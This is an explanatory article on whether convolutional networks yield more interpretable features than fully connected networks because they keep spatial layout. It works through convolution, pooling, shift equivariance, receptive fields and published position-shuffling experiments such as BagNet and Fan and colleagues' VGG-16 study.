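# Do convolutional networks learn more interpretable features than fully connected ones because they keep spatial structure?

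## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting many numbers, called weights, until most of its answers are right. Two basic designs are used for images. A fully connected network takes an image as one long list of numbers, and every unit in its first layer uses the whole list. A convolutional network keeps the image as a grid and applies small sets of weights to it, patch by patch. Interpretability is the study of what networks have learned and how they reach their answers.

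In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that convolutional networks are "(at least somewhat) interpretable", since researchers have found edge detectors and wheel detectors inside them, but that "fully connected networks do not appear to be interpretable". They make this comparison as background to a proposal about something else, and their examples are very different networks. For convolutional networks, they cite *Zoom In*, in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced units and connections through InceptionV1, a deep network for recognising photographs. For fully connected networks, they use their own example, a single layer for handwritten digits. They do not explain why the two designs should differ. An obvious possible explanation is that people can read what a convolutional network learns because the network preserves the layout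 of the image.

### One small picture, two kinds of layer

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. A colour picture has three such grids, for red, green and blue. Here is a picture of five pixels by five, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright, showing a short vertical bar:

```
0 0 1 0 0
0 0 1 0 0
0 0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

A unit is one number that the network computes from a set of inputs. The network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then usually applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

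A fully connected layer needs the picture flattened into a list of 25 numbers, with its rows written one after another. The bar is now at entries 3, 8 and 13. Each unit has 25 weights, one per entry, so its sum for this picture is w₃ + w₈ + w₁₃ plus the bias. Nothing in that sum marks entries 3 and 8 as neighbours. Flattening still keeps every pixel, always at the same place in the list, and the course notes *Convolutional Networks* point out that a fully connected network can still learn useful image patterns. It has to learn from the data the spatial relationships that the grid would have supplied. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, therefore overstates the loss slightly when it describes flattening as discarding which pixels sit next to one another.

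A convolutional layer leaves the grid alone and slides a filter over it. A filter is a small set of weights, in this case four:

```
-1  1
-1  1
```

At each position the layer multiplies the four weights by the four pixels beneath them and adds the results. The outcome is the right-hand pair of pixels minus the left-hand pair. The filter fits in sixteen positions, which gives sixteen units in a four-by-four grid. That grid is the filter's feature map:

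```
feature map      after ReLU      after pooling
0  2 -2  0       0  2  0  0      2  0
0  2 -2  0       0  2  0  0      1  0
0  1 -1  0       0  1  0  0
0  0  0  0       0  0  0  0
```

The positive numbers mark the left edge of the bar, where dark changes to bright, and the negative numbers mark its right edge. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, which removes the right edge, so a network that needs both edges must learn a second filter with the signs reversed. If the bar moves one column to the right, the responses move with it. This property is called equivariance to shifts.

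Pooling then replaces each neighbourhood of responses with one number, here the largest in each two-by-two block. The pooled map still shows that there is an edge somewhere in the left half of the picture and that the response is stronger above than below, but it no longer shows which column of the block the edge was in. Global average pooling averages the whole map into one number, here 5/16, which retains no information about layout.

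The filter's design combines two separable properties, locality and weight sharing. Locality means that each unit connects only to a small neighbourhood. The part of the image that can affect a unit is its receptive field, which here is four pixels. Weight sharing means that the same weights are used at every position. A locally connected layer has locality without weight sharing. To produce sixteen numbers from this picture, leaving biases aside, a fully connected layer needs 400 weights, a locally connected layer 64 and a convolutional layer 4. The gap widens quickly with image size. By the textbook's count, a fully connected layer of 1,000 units on a one-megapixel greyscale photograph needs a billion weights.

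A fully connected unit could compute what the filter computes at one position, although nothing in its design favours that solution. To match the filter at the top of the bar's left edge, the unit would need weights of −1 on entries 2 and 7, weights of 1 on entries 3 and 8, and zeros everywhere else.

Real layers have many filters. Each filter's output is one channel, so a layer with 16 filters has 16 channels, and each filter in the next layer spans all 16. *Convolutional Networks* follows a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit through a small network with two rounds of convolution and pooling. The maps shrink to 7 by 7 while the receptive field grows to 10 pixels across, so later units can combine edges into larger shapes. The network then flattens its 32 maps into 1,568 numbers and passes them to a fully connected layer, which produces one score for each of the ten digits. That layer holds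 15,690 of the network's 20,490 weights and biases. Because convolutional networks often end with fully connected layers, the comparison between the two types of network concerns the layers before the end.

Training sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. The network scores a picture whose label is known, and a formula called the loss expresses the error as a single number. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and each weight then shifts a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In an exercise on 1cademy, a site of teaching notes, ten such steps bring a small filter close to its target weights, but the exercise supplies the correct output for the filter itself. Ordinary training supplies only the final label, so a filter becomes an edge detector only if detecting edges helps with the labels. The course notes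 therefore warn that learned patterns "may not be easy to interpret" and that a channel need not represent a single clear concept.

### Where the design came from

The idea behind convolutional networks came from research on cats' vision. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from 303 cells and classed 233 as simple and 70 as complex. A simple cell responded to a slit or edge at a particular angle and in a particular place. A complex cell also preferred an angle but tolerated changes of place. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell gathers input from simple cells that prefer the same angle at staggered positions. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, built a computer model based on this arrangement. Its cells were grouped in planes, and all the cells in a plane had the same input weights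 at shifted positions. The model learned without labels. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained a related design by backpropagation on digits from postal codes. One of their feature maps had 576 units sharing 26 weights, and the whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters.

Le Cun and colleagues wanted fewer free parameters because they expected a fully connected network powerful enough for the task to generalise badly. They also gave up some spatial detail on purpose. They argued that higher-level features need less precise positions, so they followed each feature-extracting layer with an averaging layer that halved the resolution. None of this work was meant to make networks readable, so if convolutional features are easier for people to understand, that is a side effect.

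### Five meanings of "interpretable"

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use "feature" to mean single units, directions (weighted combinations of units) or components of circuits, and that each usage comes with its own assumptions about what makes a unit interpretable. Olah and colleagues define a feature broadly, as any single number computed from the input, but in practice they mostly mean a unit or a direction.

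"Interpretable" is even more ambiguous, because it covers at least five different abilities a viewer might have. The two-by-two filter shows how they differ.

| A person can... | For the two-by-two filter | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| name what the feature detects | "a vertical edge, dark on the left and bright on the right" | written descriptions; matches with labelled objects and textures |
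| point to where it fires | the left side of the bar | clicks on a new image, scored against a map of the responses |
| predict its response to a new image | a horizontal bar right across the picture gives zero everywhere | a choice between images the person has not seen before |
| read its computation from the weights | right-hand pixels minus left-hand pixels | inspection of weights; rebuilding the feature by hand |
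| predict how changing it alters the network's behaviour | unknown without the later layers | deleting or editing the feature and measuring the output |

A person can have one of these abilities without another. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tests naming and pointing separately, because a feature can fire in a predictable place yet be hard to describe, or be easy to name but hard to point to. Across the six vision models it compared, however, the two scores tended to rise and fall together. Older experiments mostly tested prediction. Participants looked at images that excite a unit strongly and images that excite it weakly, then picked which of two new images would excite it more. Hubel and Wiesel had used prediction to classify cells in the brain, calling a cell simple partly because they could predict its response to spots of various shapes from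 a map of its receptive field.

Reading the weights is a stricter requirement than any of these, since a person may know that a unit responds to dogs without knowing how the network computes that response. Olah and colleagues set a still stricter standard, arguing that someone who understands a circuit should be able to say what will change when its weights are edited.

The last row of the table is the easiest to forget, but a tidy filter may have no effect on anything that matters. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish what a unit responds to, whether the network uses that information, and what job the unit does. They report that in work on convolutional networks, a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task, though interventions showed that some readable units do have a function. A picture of what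 excites a unit is therefore evidence about whether the unit can be named, but not much evidence about its effect on the output.

Many units are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no single name describes them well. Olah and colleagues give the example of a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Colin and colleagues allowed 38 active features at a time, from a dictionary of 7,680 for most of their models.

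### Two questions in one

The claim that convolutional features are more interpretable because the network keeps spatial structure raises two questions. The first is how much of the image's layout the network keeps, if any, and through how many layers. The second is whether that layout helps people understand the features, in any of the five senses of "interpretable". Mathematical derivation and experiments that scramble positions inside a network help answer the first. Researchers study the second by inspecting weights, synthesising pictures that excite a unit, labelling units, testing people and intervening on behaviour.

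Showing that a network keeps spatial layout does not settle whether people can understand its features. The cat-and-car unit, for example, is in a convolutional layer. Its feature map can show exactly where in a photograph it fired, but a person would still need to see the photograph to tell whether it fired for a cat or a car. Layout helps most directly with locating what a unit responded to, because a feature map already records positions. A unit in a fully connected layer gives one number for the whole image, so finding the region responsible requires another method.

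The claim that spatial structure causes the difference needs its own evidence. InceptionV1 and a one-layer digit classifier differ in depth, training images and task as well as in the kind of layer, so any of these could explain a difference in readability. A cleaner test would change only the kind of layer, but even then the number of weights could explain the result. The filter in the example is easy to read partly because it has four weights where a fully connected unit has 25, and fewer weights are easier to read whether or not they preserve a grid. Locally connected layers help test the role of weight sharing, since they keep the small neighbourhoods but don't share weights. If their features were as readable as convolutional ones, weight sharing could not be the reason.

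## What convolution and pooling keep of an image's layout

The difference between the two kinds of layer is easiest to see in their formulas. For a fully connected layer, write the flattened image as a list x and put the weights of unit i in row i of a table W. The unit's value is

```
h[i] = σ( Σ_j W[i,j] · x[j] + bias[i] )
```

where σ is a simple function such as ReLU. A unit in a convolutional layer has a row p, a column q and a channel o:

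```
h[p,q,o] = σ( Σ_a Σ_b Σ_c w[a,b,c,o] · x[s·p+a, s·q+b, c] + bias[o] )
```

The offsets a and b range only over the filter's few rows and columns, which gives locality. The weights w do not depend on p or q, which gives weight sharing. The stride s is the distance the filter moves from one position to the next.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Ignoring biases, a fully connected layer of 4,096 units that takes this image as input needs 150,528 × 4,096 = 616,562,688 weights. A convolutional layer with 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels needs 7 × 7 × 3 × 96 = 14,112. With a stride of 2 and a margin of zeros around the image, those filters produce 112 × 112 × 96 = 1,204,224 units. A fully connected layer with that many units would need about 181 billion weights. Connecting each unit to only a 7 by 7 patch of the image would cut this by a factor of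 1,024, to about 177 million. Sharing each filter's weights across all 12,544 positions in the map cuts it by a further factor of 12,544, to 14,112.

Anyone can rewrite a convolutional layer as a fully connected one. For the filter (−1, 1) on a row of five pixels, the table W is

```
-1  1  0  0  0
 0 -1  1  0  0
 0  0 -1  1  0
 0  0  0 -1  1
```

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, conclude that expressive power cannot explain the success of convolutional networks, since fully connected networks can express all the same functions and more. The difference must therefore come from which functions the networks learn in training.

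### Shuffling the pixels

Suppose someone shuffles the pixels of every image in one fixed way. Let P be the table that does the reordering, so that Px is the shuffled list, and let Pᵀ be the table that undoes it. Then

```
W x = W (Pᵀ P) x = (W Pᵀ)(P x)
```

The matrix WPᵀ is W with its columns in the same new order as the pixels. So for every fully connected network that works on ordinary images, there is another that gives exactly the same answers on the shuffled versions.

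If its starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, a fully connected network learns equally well, on average over random starts, from ordinary images and from images shuffled by a fixed permutation P. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the first-layer sums. On an image x, one step of gradient descent with step size η adds −η δ xᵀ to the first-layer weights W. A network with first-layer weights WPᵀ and identical later layers computes the same sums from the shuffled image Px, so it has the same δ. Its step adds −η δ (Px)ᵀ, which equals (−η δ xᵀ)Pᵀ, the same change with its columns reordered. The two networks therefore stay matched after every step, and W and WPᵀ are equally likely starting points because the weights are drawn independently from one distribution.

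Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, prove this for networks of any depth and width. The result also holds for Adam and AdaGrad, two popular variants of gradient descent, and the condition on starting weights applies only to the first layer. The symmetry is even stronger for plain gradient descent from normally distributed starting weights, where no rotation of the data makes a difference, even one that mixes the values of different pixels.

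Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, tested the prediction on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The fully connected network consisted of the convolutional network's own last layers. These are the best test accuracies, with one fixed shuffle for all training and test images:

| Images | Convolutional, natural | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, natural | Fully connected, shuffled |
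|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

On CIFAR-10 the shuffle removed the convolutional network's advantage of almost 30 points. Shuffling only square tiles of the photographs, as Ivan also did, was less damaging, but accuracy fell as the tiles got smaller. *Position* (2025), a paper on measures of generalisation, found the same pattern on MNIST with ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network. Applying the same shuffle to training and test images left the fully connected network's error at about 0.03 but raised ResNet-50's from between 0.014 and 0.025 to between 0.041 and 0.060. When training and test images were shuffled in unrelated ways, both networks did little better than guessing.

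Flattening an image destroys no information, and neither does shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so statistics over many images show roughly which pixels were adjacent. A fully connected network, however, has no built-in preference for combining neighbouring pixels.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz show how much that preference can matter with a task in which the label depends on a few neighbouring bits somewhere in a long list. Gradient descent can train a convolutional network of moderate size to solve it. It fails with a fully connected network unless the network is enormous, because its starting weights don't depend on the order of the bits, which makes neighbouring bits as hard to find as bits scattered at random. A locally connected network also provably succeeds, so locality is enough here without weight sharing.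 Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also compared networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10, and the convolutional ones were more accurate whatever the number of weights. Neither the proofs nor the experiments measure how easy the features are to interpret.

### Which weights a person can draw

A person can reshape the weights of a first-layer fully connected unit into a picture, but must know the order in which the programmer flattened the image, because the network does not record it. If the network were trained on images whose pixels had all been shuffled in the same way, the picture would look like scattered dots until the reader undid the shuffle. Any smooth shape in such a picture therefore comes from the training images, because the layer's design does not favour smooth shapes over scattered ones.

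The weights of a second-layer unit in a fully connected network can't be meaningfully arranged into a picture, as first-layer weights can, because the unit's inputs are hidden units with no positions. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) gives the standard argument, which is that reordering a hidden layer's units, along with the weights into and out of them, doesn't change the network's output. A reader could arrange a second-layer unit's 4,096 weights in a 64-by-64 square, but which weights ended up side by side would be arbitrary. Multiplying each first-layer picture by the corresponding second-layer weight and adding up the results gives a picture indirectly, but it is exact only if there is no ReLU between the layers.

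By the same argument, a reader can reorder the channels in a convolutional network, but not the rows and columns, because the next filter's weights refer to them by offset, such as one row up and one column to the left. A second-layer filter of 3 by 3 positions that spans 96 channels has 864 weights, which a person can draw as 96 small grids. Each grid shows where, around the unit's own position, a response in that channel raises or lowers the sum. Filters in every convolutional layer can be drawn this way.

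The order of the 96 grids is arbitrary, however, and they mean little until the reader knows what each channel detects. Many networks also contain 1 by 1 filters, which combine channels at a single position. These filters have no spatial pattern to draw, so reading one is much like reading a row of weights in a fully connected layer.

### Why a shift of the image shifts the feature map

A feature map is useful as a map only if a response at some position means the same thing as a response anywhere else. Equivariance to shifts expresses this exactly, and the proof takes two lines. Take a row of pixels x and let Sx be the same row moved d places to the right, so that (Sx)[i] = x[i − d]. Write w ∗ x for the filter's responses at a stride of 1:

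```
(w ∗ x)[i]  = Σ_a w[a] · x[i + a]
(w ∗ Sx)[i] = Σ_a w[a] · x[i + a − d] = (w ∗ x)[i − d]
```

Shifting the image by d places shifts the responses by d places. Adding the same bias at every position and applying ReLU to each number separately preserve this equivariance, so it holds for any stack of such layers. The proof depends on weight sharing. In a locally connected layer, the weights w would change with the position i, and the last step would fail. The proof doesn't depend on locality, so a filter as wide as the image would also be equivariant.

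The proof assumes an endless row of pixels. In a real image, a shift pushes some pixels off one side and brings new ones in on the other. Most networks also surround each map with zeros so that filters can reach the border, and these zeros mark the edge. If a uniformly bright row, 1 1 1 1, is padded with a zero at each end, the filter (−1, 1) gives 1 0 0 0 −1, responding only at the two borders. Later layers can combine such responses into information about absolute position, which a purely equivariant network would not have.

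### What subsampling does

Stride and pooling break equivariance inside the image as well. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, explains this by splitting max-pooling into two steps. The layer takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair, at every offset, and then keeps only every second result. Here are both steps for a row with two bright bars, treating the row as a ring so that borders don't interfere:

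```
input                      0  0  1  1  0  0  1  1
maximum at every offset    0  1  1  1  0  1  1  1
keep every second value    0     1     0     1
keep the ones between         1     1     1     1
```

Pooling the row gives 0 1 0 1. If the image moves by one pixel, pooling keeps the other half of the maxima and gives 1 1 1 1. The first pooled map shows two separate bars, and the second shows a solid strip. A shift of two pixels only moves 0 1 0 1 along by one place. Zhang calls this periodic equivariance.

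Taking the maximum is not the cause. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) traces the fault to subsampling at fixed positions, whatever operation comes before it. The same row of pixels shows this for several operations, each of which halves the resolution:

| Operation | Result | Result after a one-pixel shift | Average of the map, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
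| Max-pooling | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| Average pooling | 0 1 0 1 | 1/2 1/2 1/2 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Filter (−1, 1) with stride 2, then ReLU | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 0, 1/2 |
| Maximum, then blur, then subsampling | 1/2 1 1/2 1 | 3/4 3/4 3/4 3/4 | 3/4, 3/4 |

Max-pooling keeps only the largest response in each window and discards its position. Average pooling keeps the total of the window's responses but not their arrangement. The strided edge filter skips every second position, so here it misses every edge in the row until the image moves.

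A strided convolution with enough filters can keep all the information in an image. For example, four 2 by 2 filters, each copying a different pixel of the block, would move the whole picture into four channels at half the resolution. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) describes replacing pooling with strided convolution as learning the pooling operation instead of fixing it. In its best comparison on CIFAR-10, replacing max-pooling with strided convolutions lowered the error from 9.74% to 9.08%. Adding convolutions but keeping the pooling gave 9.31%, so most of the gain came from the extra layers. Pooling was evidently unnecessary for good accuracy on these images, but what the strided convolutions keep of the layout depends on their learned weights.

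The last row of the table shows Zhang's remedy, a blur between the maximum and the subsampling, which brings the two results closer together. In VGG, a plain stack of convolutions and max-pooling layers, Zhang found that equivariance was perfect up to the first subsampling step and declined further at each later one, with the shift needed for an exact match doubling every time. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the blur made ResNet-50's answers to shifted copies of an image agree up to 2.1 percentage points more often and raised its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points.

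Without a remedy, shifting an image slightly can have a large effect on a network's answers. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved ImageNet photographs by a single pixel and counted how often a network's top answer changed. For three standard networks, it changed for 6 to 7% of ordinary crops and 18 to 20% of small images placed on a black background. The highest rate in any of their tests was close to 30%. When they trained classifiers on early layers, the rate was below 5%, and it rose with depth. They consider blurring only a partial solution.

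Another remedy is adaptive polyphase sampling, a method by Chaman and Dokmanic that *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) describes. It keeps whichever half of the values has more energy. For the row of two bars, it would choose 1 1 1 1 both times. This is consistent but loses the gap between the bars, so stability under shifts does not guarantee a map that a person can read.

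### How much of the image a deep unit covers

A row and a column in a deep layer correspond to a region of the image, and the size of that region follows from the filter sizes and strides. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a rule that works backwards from the last layer. Let r be the width of the region that affects one final unit, measured in positions of a given layer. For a layer with filter width k and stride s,

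```
r(layer below) = s · r(this layer) + (k − s)
```

starting from r = 1 at the top. The small digit network described earlier has two 3-by-3 convolutions, each followed by pooling in blocks of two by two. Going down through pooling, convolution, pooling and convolution, r grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and finally 10 pixels.

For VGG-16, the version of VGG with 16 layers of weights, the rule gives a receptive field 212 pixels wide. The network's last map is 7 by 7 for a 224-pixel image, with neighbouring units centred 32 pixels apart. The middle unit's receptive field runs from pixel 6 to pixel 217, almost the full width of the image. A corner unit's field starts 90 pixels outside the image, so a large part of it contains only the margin of zeros. In ResNet-50 the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, and every unit in the last map, even in the corners, can respond to any pixel in the image. Based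 on receptive field size alone, the row and column of such a unit would not show which part of the image it was responding to.

The pixels in this count have very unequal influence on the unit, however, because many more paths lead to it from a central pixel than from one at the edge of the field. In a stack of four layers whose filters are two pixels wide with equal weights, the numbers of paths from five neighbouring pixels are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. With more layers, this pattern approaches a bell curve. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) prove in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that, under simplifying assumptions, the curve's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number. They call the region with noticeable influence the effective receptive field, and measure a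 pixel's influence by how much the unit's value changes when the pixel changes slightly.

In a network for labelling street scenes, the full receptive field was 505 pixels wide. The effective receptive field was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 after, still less than a tenth of the full field's area. Luo and colleagues conclude that much local information remains after many layers. They averaged their measure over images, so it shows that position usually remains informative, but a particular response may have come from outside the centre of the field.

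### From the last map to an answer

A classifier has to turn its last feature maps into one score per class. Flattening puts the maps' values in a fixed order, and the fully connected layer that follows has a separate weight for each position in each channel. A person can still arrange each unit's weights into small grids, one per channel, because the inputs have known positions. The units themselves have no positions, so the weights of any later layer can't be arranged this way. What the fully connected layer learns about a feature in one position also doesn't transfer to other positions.

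Global average pooling, by contrast, keeps only each channel's average response. Azulay and Weiss prove that this average is invariant (stays exactly the same when the image moves) if no earlier layer subsamples, because a shift reorders the terms of a sum without changing the total. With subsampling, the average is invariant only if the responses vary smoothly enough for the remaining samples to represent them. In the last column of the table above, for example, moving the image by one pixel doubles the average of the max-pooled map but leaves the average of the blurred map at 3/4.

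In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) compared the two endings in VGG-16 on 160 ImageNet classes. Replacing the flattened ending with global average pooling and a single layer of class scores cut the trainable weights and biases from 5,243,040 to 82,080, which is one weight for each pairing of 512 channels with 160 classes, plus 160 biases. Across their versions with global average pooling, the average relative loss under shifts fell from 0.09 to 0.05. Some sensitivity to shifts remained, in a repeating pattern that they attribute to the earlier pooling layers.

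The version with averaging is easier for a person to read in one respect, because each class score is a weighted sum of 512 numbers. The averaging discards layout only for the layers above it, so a researcher can still look at the maps below to see where a channel responded.

### Hinton's objection to pooling

Geoffrey Hinton raised the best-known objection to pooling in a Reddit question-and-answer session in 2014. He called pooling a big mistake and said it was a disaster that it worked so well. He argued that pooling over non-overlapping blocks discards information about where things are, which a network needs to detect precise relationships between an object's parts. For example, two eyes, a nose and a mouth make a face only in the right arrangement. Hinton proposed capsules, groups of units whose outputs explicitly represent a part's position and orientation as well as its presence.

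One reply, which Hinton partly granted, is that overlapping pooling windows can preserve position. Suppose a feature fires at just one position in a row, and the windows are three wide and start at every second position. The first three windows then cover positions 0 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 6. A response at position 2 activates the first and second windows, one at position 3 only the second, and one at position 4 the second and third. The windows together give the exact position, though no single window does. With non-overlapping windows two wide, positions 2 and 3 would give identical results. Springenberg and colleagues note that networks of the time typically used overlapping windows. Overlap works less well when several responses fall close together, and Hinton still doubted that it was the best way to represent pose.

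Springenberg and colleagues' result without pooling layers addresses a different part of the objection by showing that a network doesn't need a fixed rule for discarding positions. However, the layers they use in place of pooling also subsample, so one-pixel shifts cause the same problem.

A convolutional layer can detect an arrangement of parts before the next pooling step blurs their positions. For example, a filter can respond to an eye above and to the left of a nose, so that the value of a single channel represents their relative position. Pooling may then lose the pair's exact location but keep the fact that the two parts were in that arrangement. This works only if the arrangement fits within the unit's receptive field and training produces a filter for it. A network without such filters could still score well by adding up parts wherever they occur, and only experiments on trained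 networks can show which of the two methods they use.

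## Experiments that scramble positions inside convolutional networks

Researchers have tested how much a trained network depends on the arrangement of an object's parts by scrambling positions inside the network and measuring how much worse it performs.

### Removing position from one layer

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) used a copy of AlexNet, a network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. They took one layer's responses, removed the information about position, and gave the rest to a linear classifier, which had to recognise 20 kinds of object in photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset.

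They removed positions in two ways. One was to keep only the largest response in each feature map. The other was to shuffle the positions differently for every image, while keeping the responses of all channels at one position together. The scores are mean average precision, for which 100 is perfect:

| Convolutional layer | Intact | Positions shuffled | Largest response only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
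| 2 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 40.1 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 54.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |

Shuffling reduced the first layer's score by 40% and the fifth layer's by only 9%. The trend is less regular when measured in points, since the second layer lost the most. Keeping only the largest response raised the score at layers 3 and 4. On ImageNet, the same treatment of the fifth layer lowered accuracy only from 43.2% to 41.5%.

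Object detection, which requires locating objects as well as identifying them, depended much more on position. When Agrawal and colleagues kept only the largest responses of the fifth layer, without their positions, the detection score fell from 47.6 to 25.4. It fell only to 45.7 when they kept the positions but replaced every positive response with 1. The fifth layer evidently still holds useful spatial information, but classification needs little of it.

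### Shuffling after training and during training

These tests used a new classifier, so they don't show whether AlexNet's own later layers depended on the layout. In *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020) shuffled positions inside the network itself, using VGG-16 and CIFAR-100, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in 100 classes. They shuffled the positions in every feature map before each of the last four of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, with a fresh shuffle on every pass. For comparison, they also tried shuffling the order of the channels instead of the positions.

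| What they shuffled | In training | In testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no | 74.10% |
| Positions | no | yes | 23.49% |
| Positions | yes | yes | 74.07% |
| Positions | yes | no | 73.74% |
| Channels | no | yes | 1.04% |
| Channels | yes | yes | 67.56% |
| Channels | yes | no | 67.80% |

The figures of 23.49% and 74.07% are compatible because they come from different networks and measure different things. Shuffling only at test time shows whether the weights from ordinary training rely on the layout, and they clearly do. Shuffling during training as well shows whether the task requires any layout in those layers. On these photographs it doesn't, because training can find other weights that work without it. The layers before the shuffle can learn to detect more, and the layers after it can learn to ignore where a response occurs.

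Shuffling the channels of the ordinary network reduced its accuracy to chance, but a network trained under the same shuffle reached 67.56%. The ordinary network therefore relied on the identity of its channels, even though training with the shuffle can make up for much of the lost accuracy. Because training can compensate in this way, the 74.07% does not show that an ordinary VGG-16 ignores layout.

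The 23.49% may in turn exaggerate the reliance on layout, because Fan and colleagues shuffled each feature map separately. Suppose that one channel detects ears and another fur, and that a unit in the next layer fires only if both respond at the same position:

```
                       ear map   fur map   both at one position?
original                1 0       1 0       yes
                        0 0       0 0
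shuffled together       0 0       0 0       yes
                        0 1       0 1
shuffled separately     0 1       0 0       no
                        0 0       1 0
```

Agrawal and colleagues moved the channels together, so features at the same position, such as an ear and fur, stayed together when they moved. Shuffling each channel separately breaks up these combinations, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

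When Fan and colleagues trained VGG-16 with shuffled positions in the last 54% of its layers, it still reached 71.44% accuracy. With 77% of the layers shuffled, it reached 57.05%, compared with 4.84% when they shuffled channels instead of positions. ResNet-50 lost 0.17 points with the last 30% of its layers shuffled and 2.48 points with about half shuffled. Fan and colleagues also averaged each feature map partway through the network and replaced all the later convolutional layers with fully connected ones. On ImageNet images shrunk to 32 pixels, the altered VGG-16 scored 46.05%, compared with 46.59% for the original.

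Small pictures make these results look stronger than they are. In the standard VGG-16 design, four pooling layers would shrink a 32-pixel picture to 2 by 2 positions before the last three convolutional layers, which leaves little to shuffle. Fan and colleagues had to modify ResNet-50 because its last maps would otherwise have had only one position. On full-size ImageNet photographs, they report small changes in accuracy with far fewer layers shuffled. VGG-16 improved from 72.96% to 73.51% with the last 8% of its layers shuffled. ResNet-50 lost 0.8 points with the last 6% shuffled, and the deeper ResNet-152 lost 1.0 point with the last 2% shuffled.

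The detection experiment is consistent with the earlier one. Shuffling positions in the last layer before the detection head, in both training and testing, cut the score from 50 to 34. The share of predictions that named the right object hardly changed (73.3% without shuffling, 73.7% with it), but the share with the right name and a badly placed box doubled from 14.2% to 28.4%.

### Networks that ignore arrangement by design

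In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks that cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters, so that each unit in the last feature map depends on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier scores every patch for every class, and the network averages the scores over the image. With 33-pixel patches, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

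Since the final score is a plain average, a map of the patch scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed. Brendel and Bethge used such maps to explain particular successes and errors. For example, the network often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs tend to hold the fish up. It mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because the picture included sliced green cucumber. The layout of the patch scores helps a person interpret the decision, even though it doesn't affect the decision. Brendel and Bethge define interpretability narrowly, as the way evidence from small patches adds up to a decision. This leaves open whether anyone could name the 2,048 features behind each patch's scores.

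They also argue that ordinary networks work in a similar way. When they scrambled photographs in a way that kept local textures but destroyed overall shapes, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the images became hard for people to recognise. When they masked several patches of a photograph, the effect on VGG-16 was close to the sum of the effects of masking each patch alone, provided the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. A network that checked how distant parts fit together would not behave like this. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts, so the argument is weaker for them.

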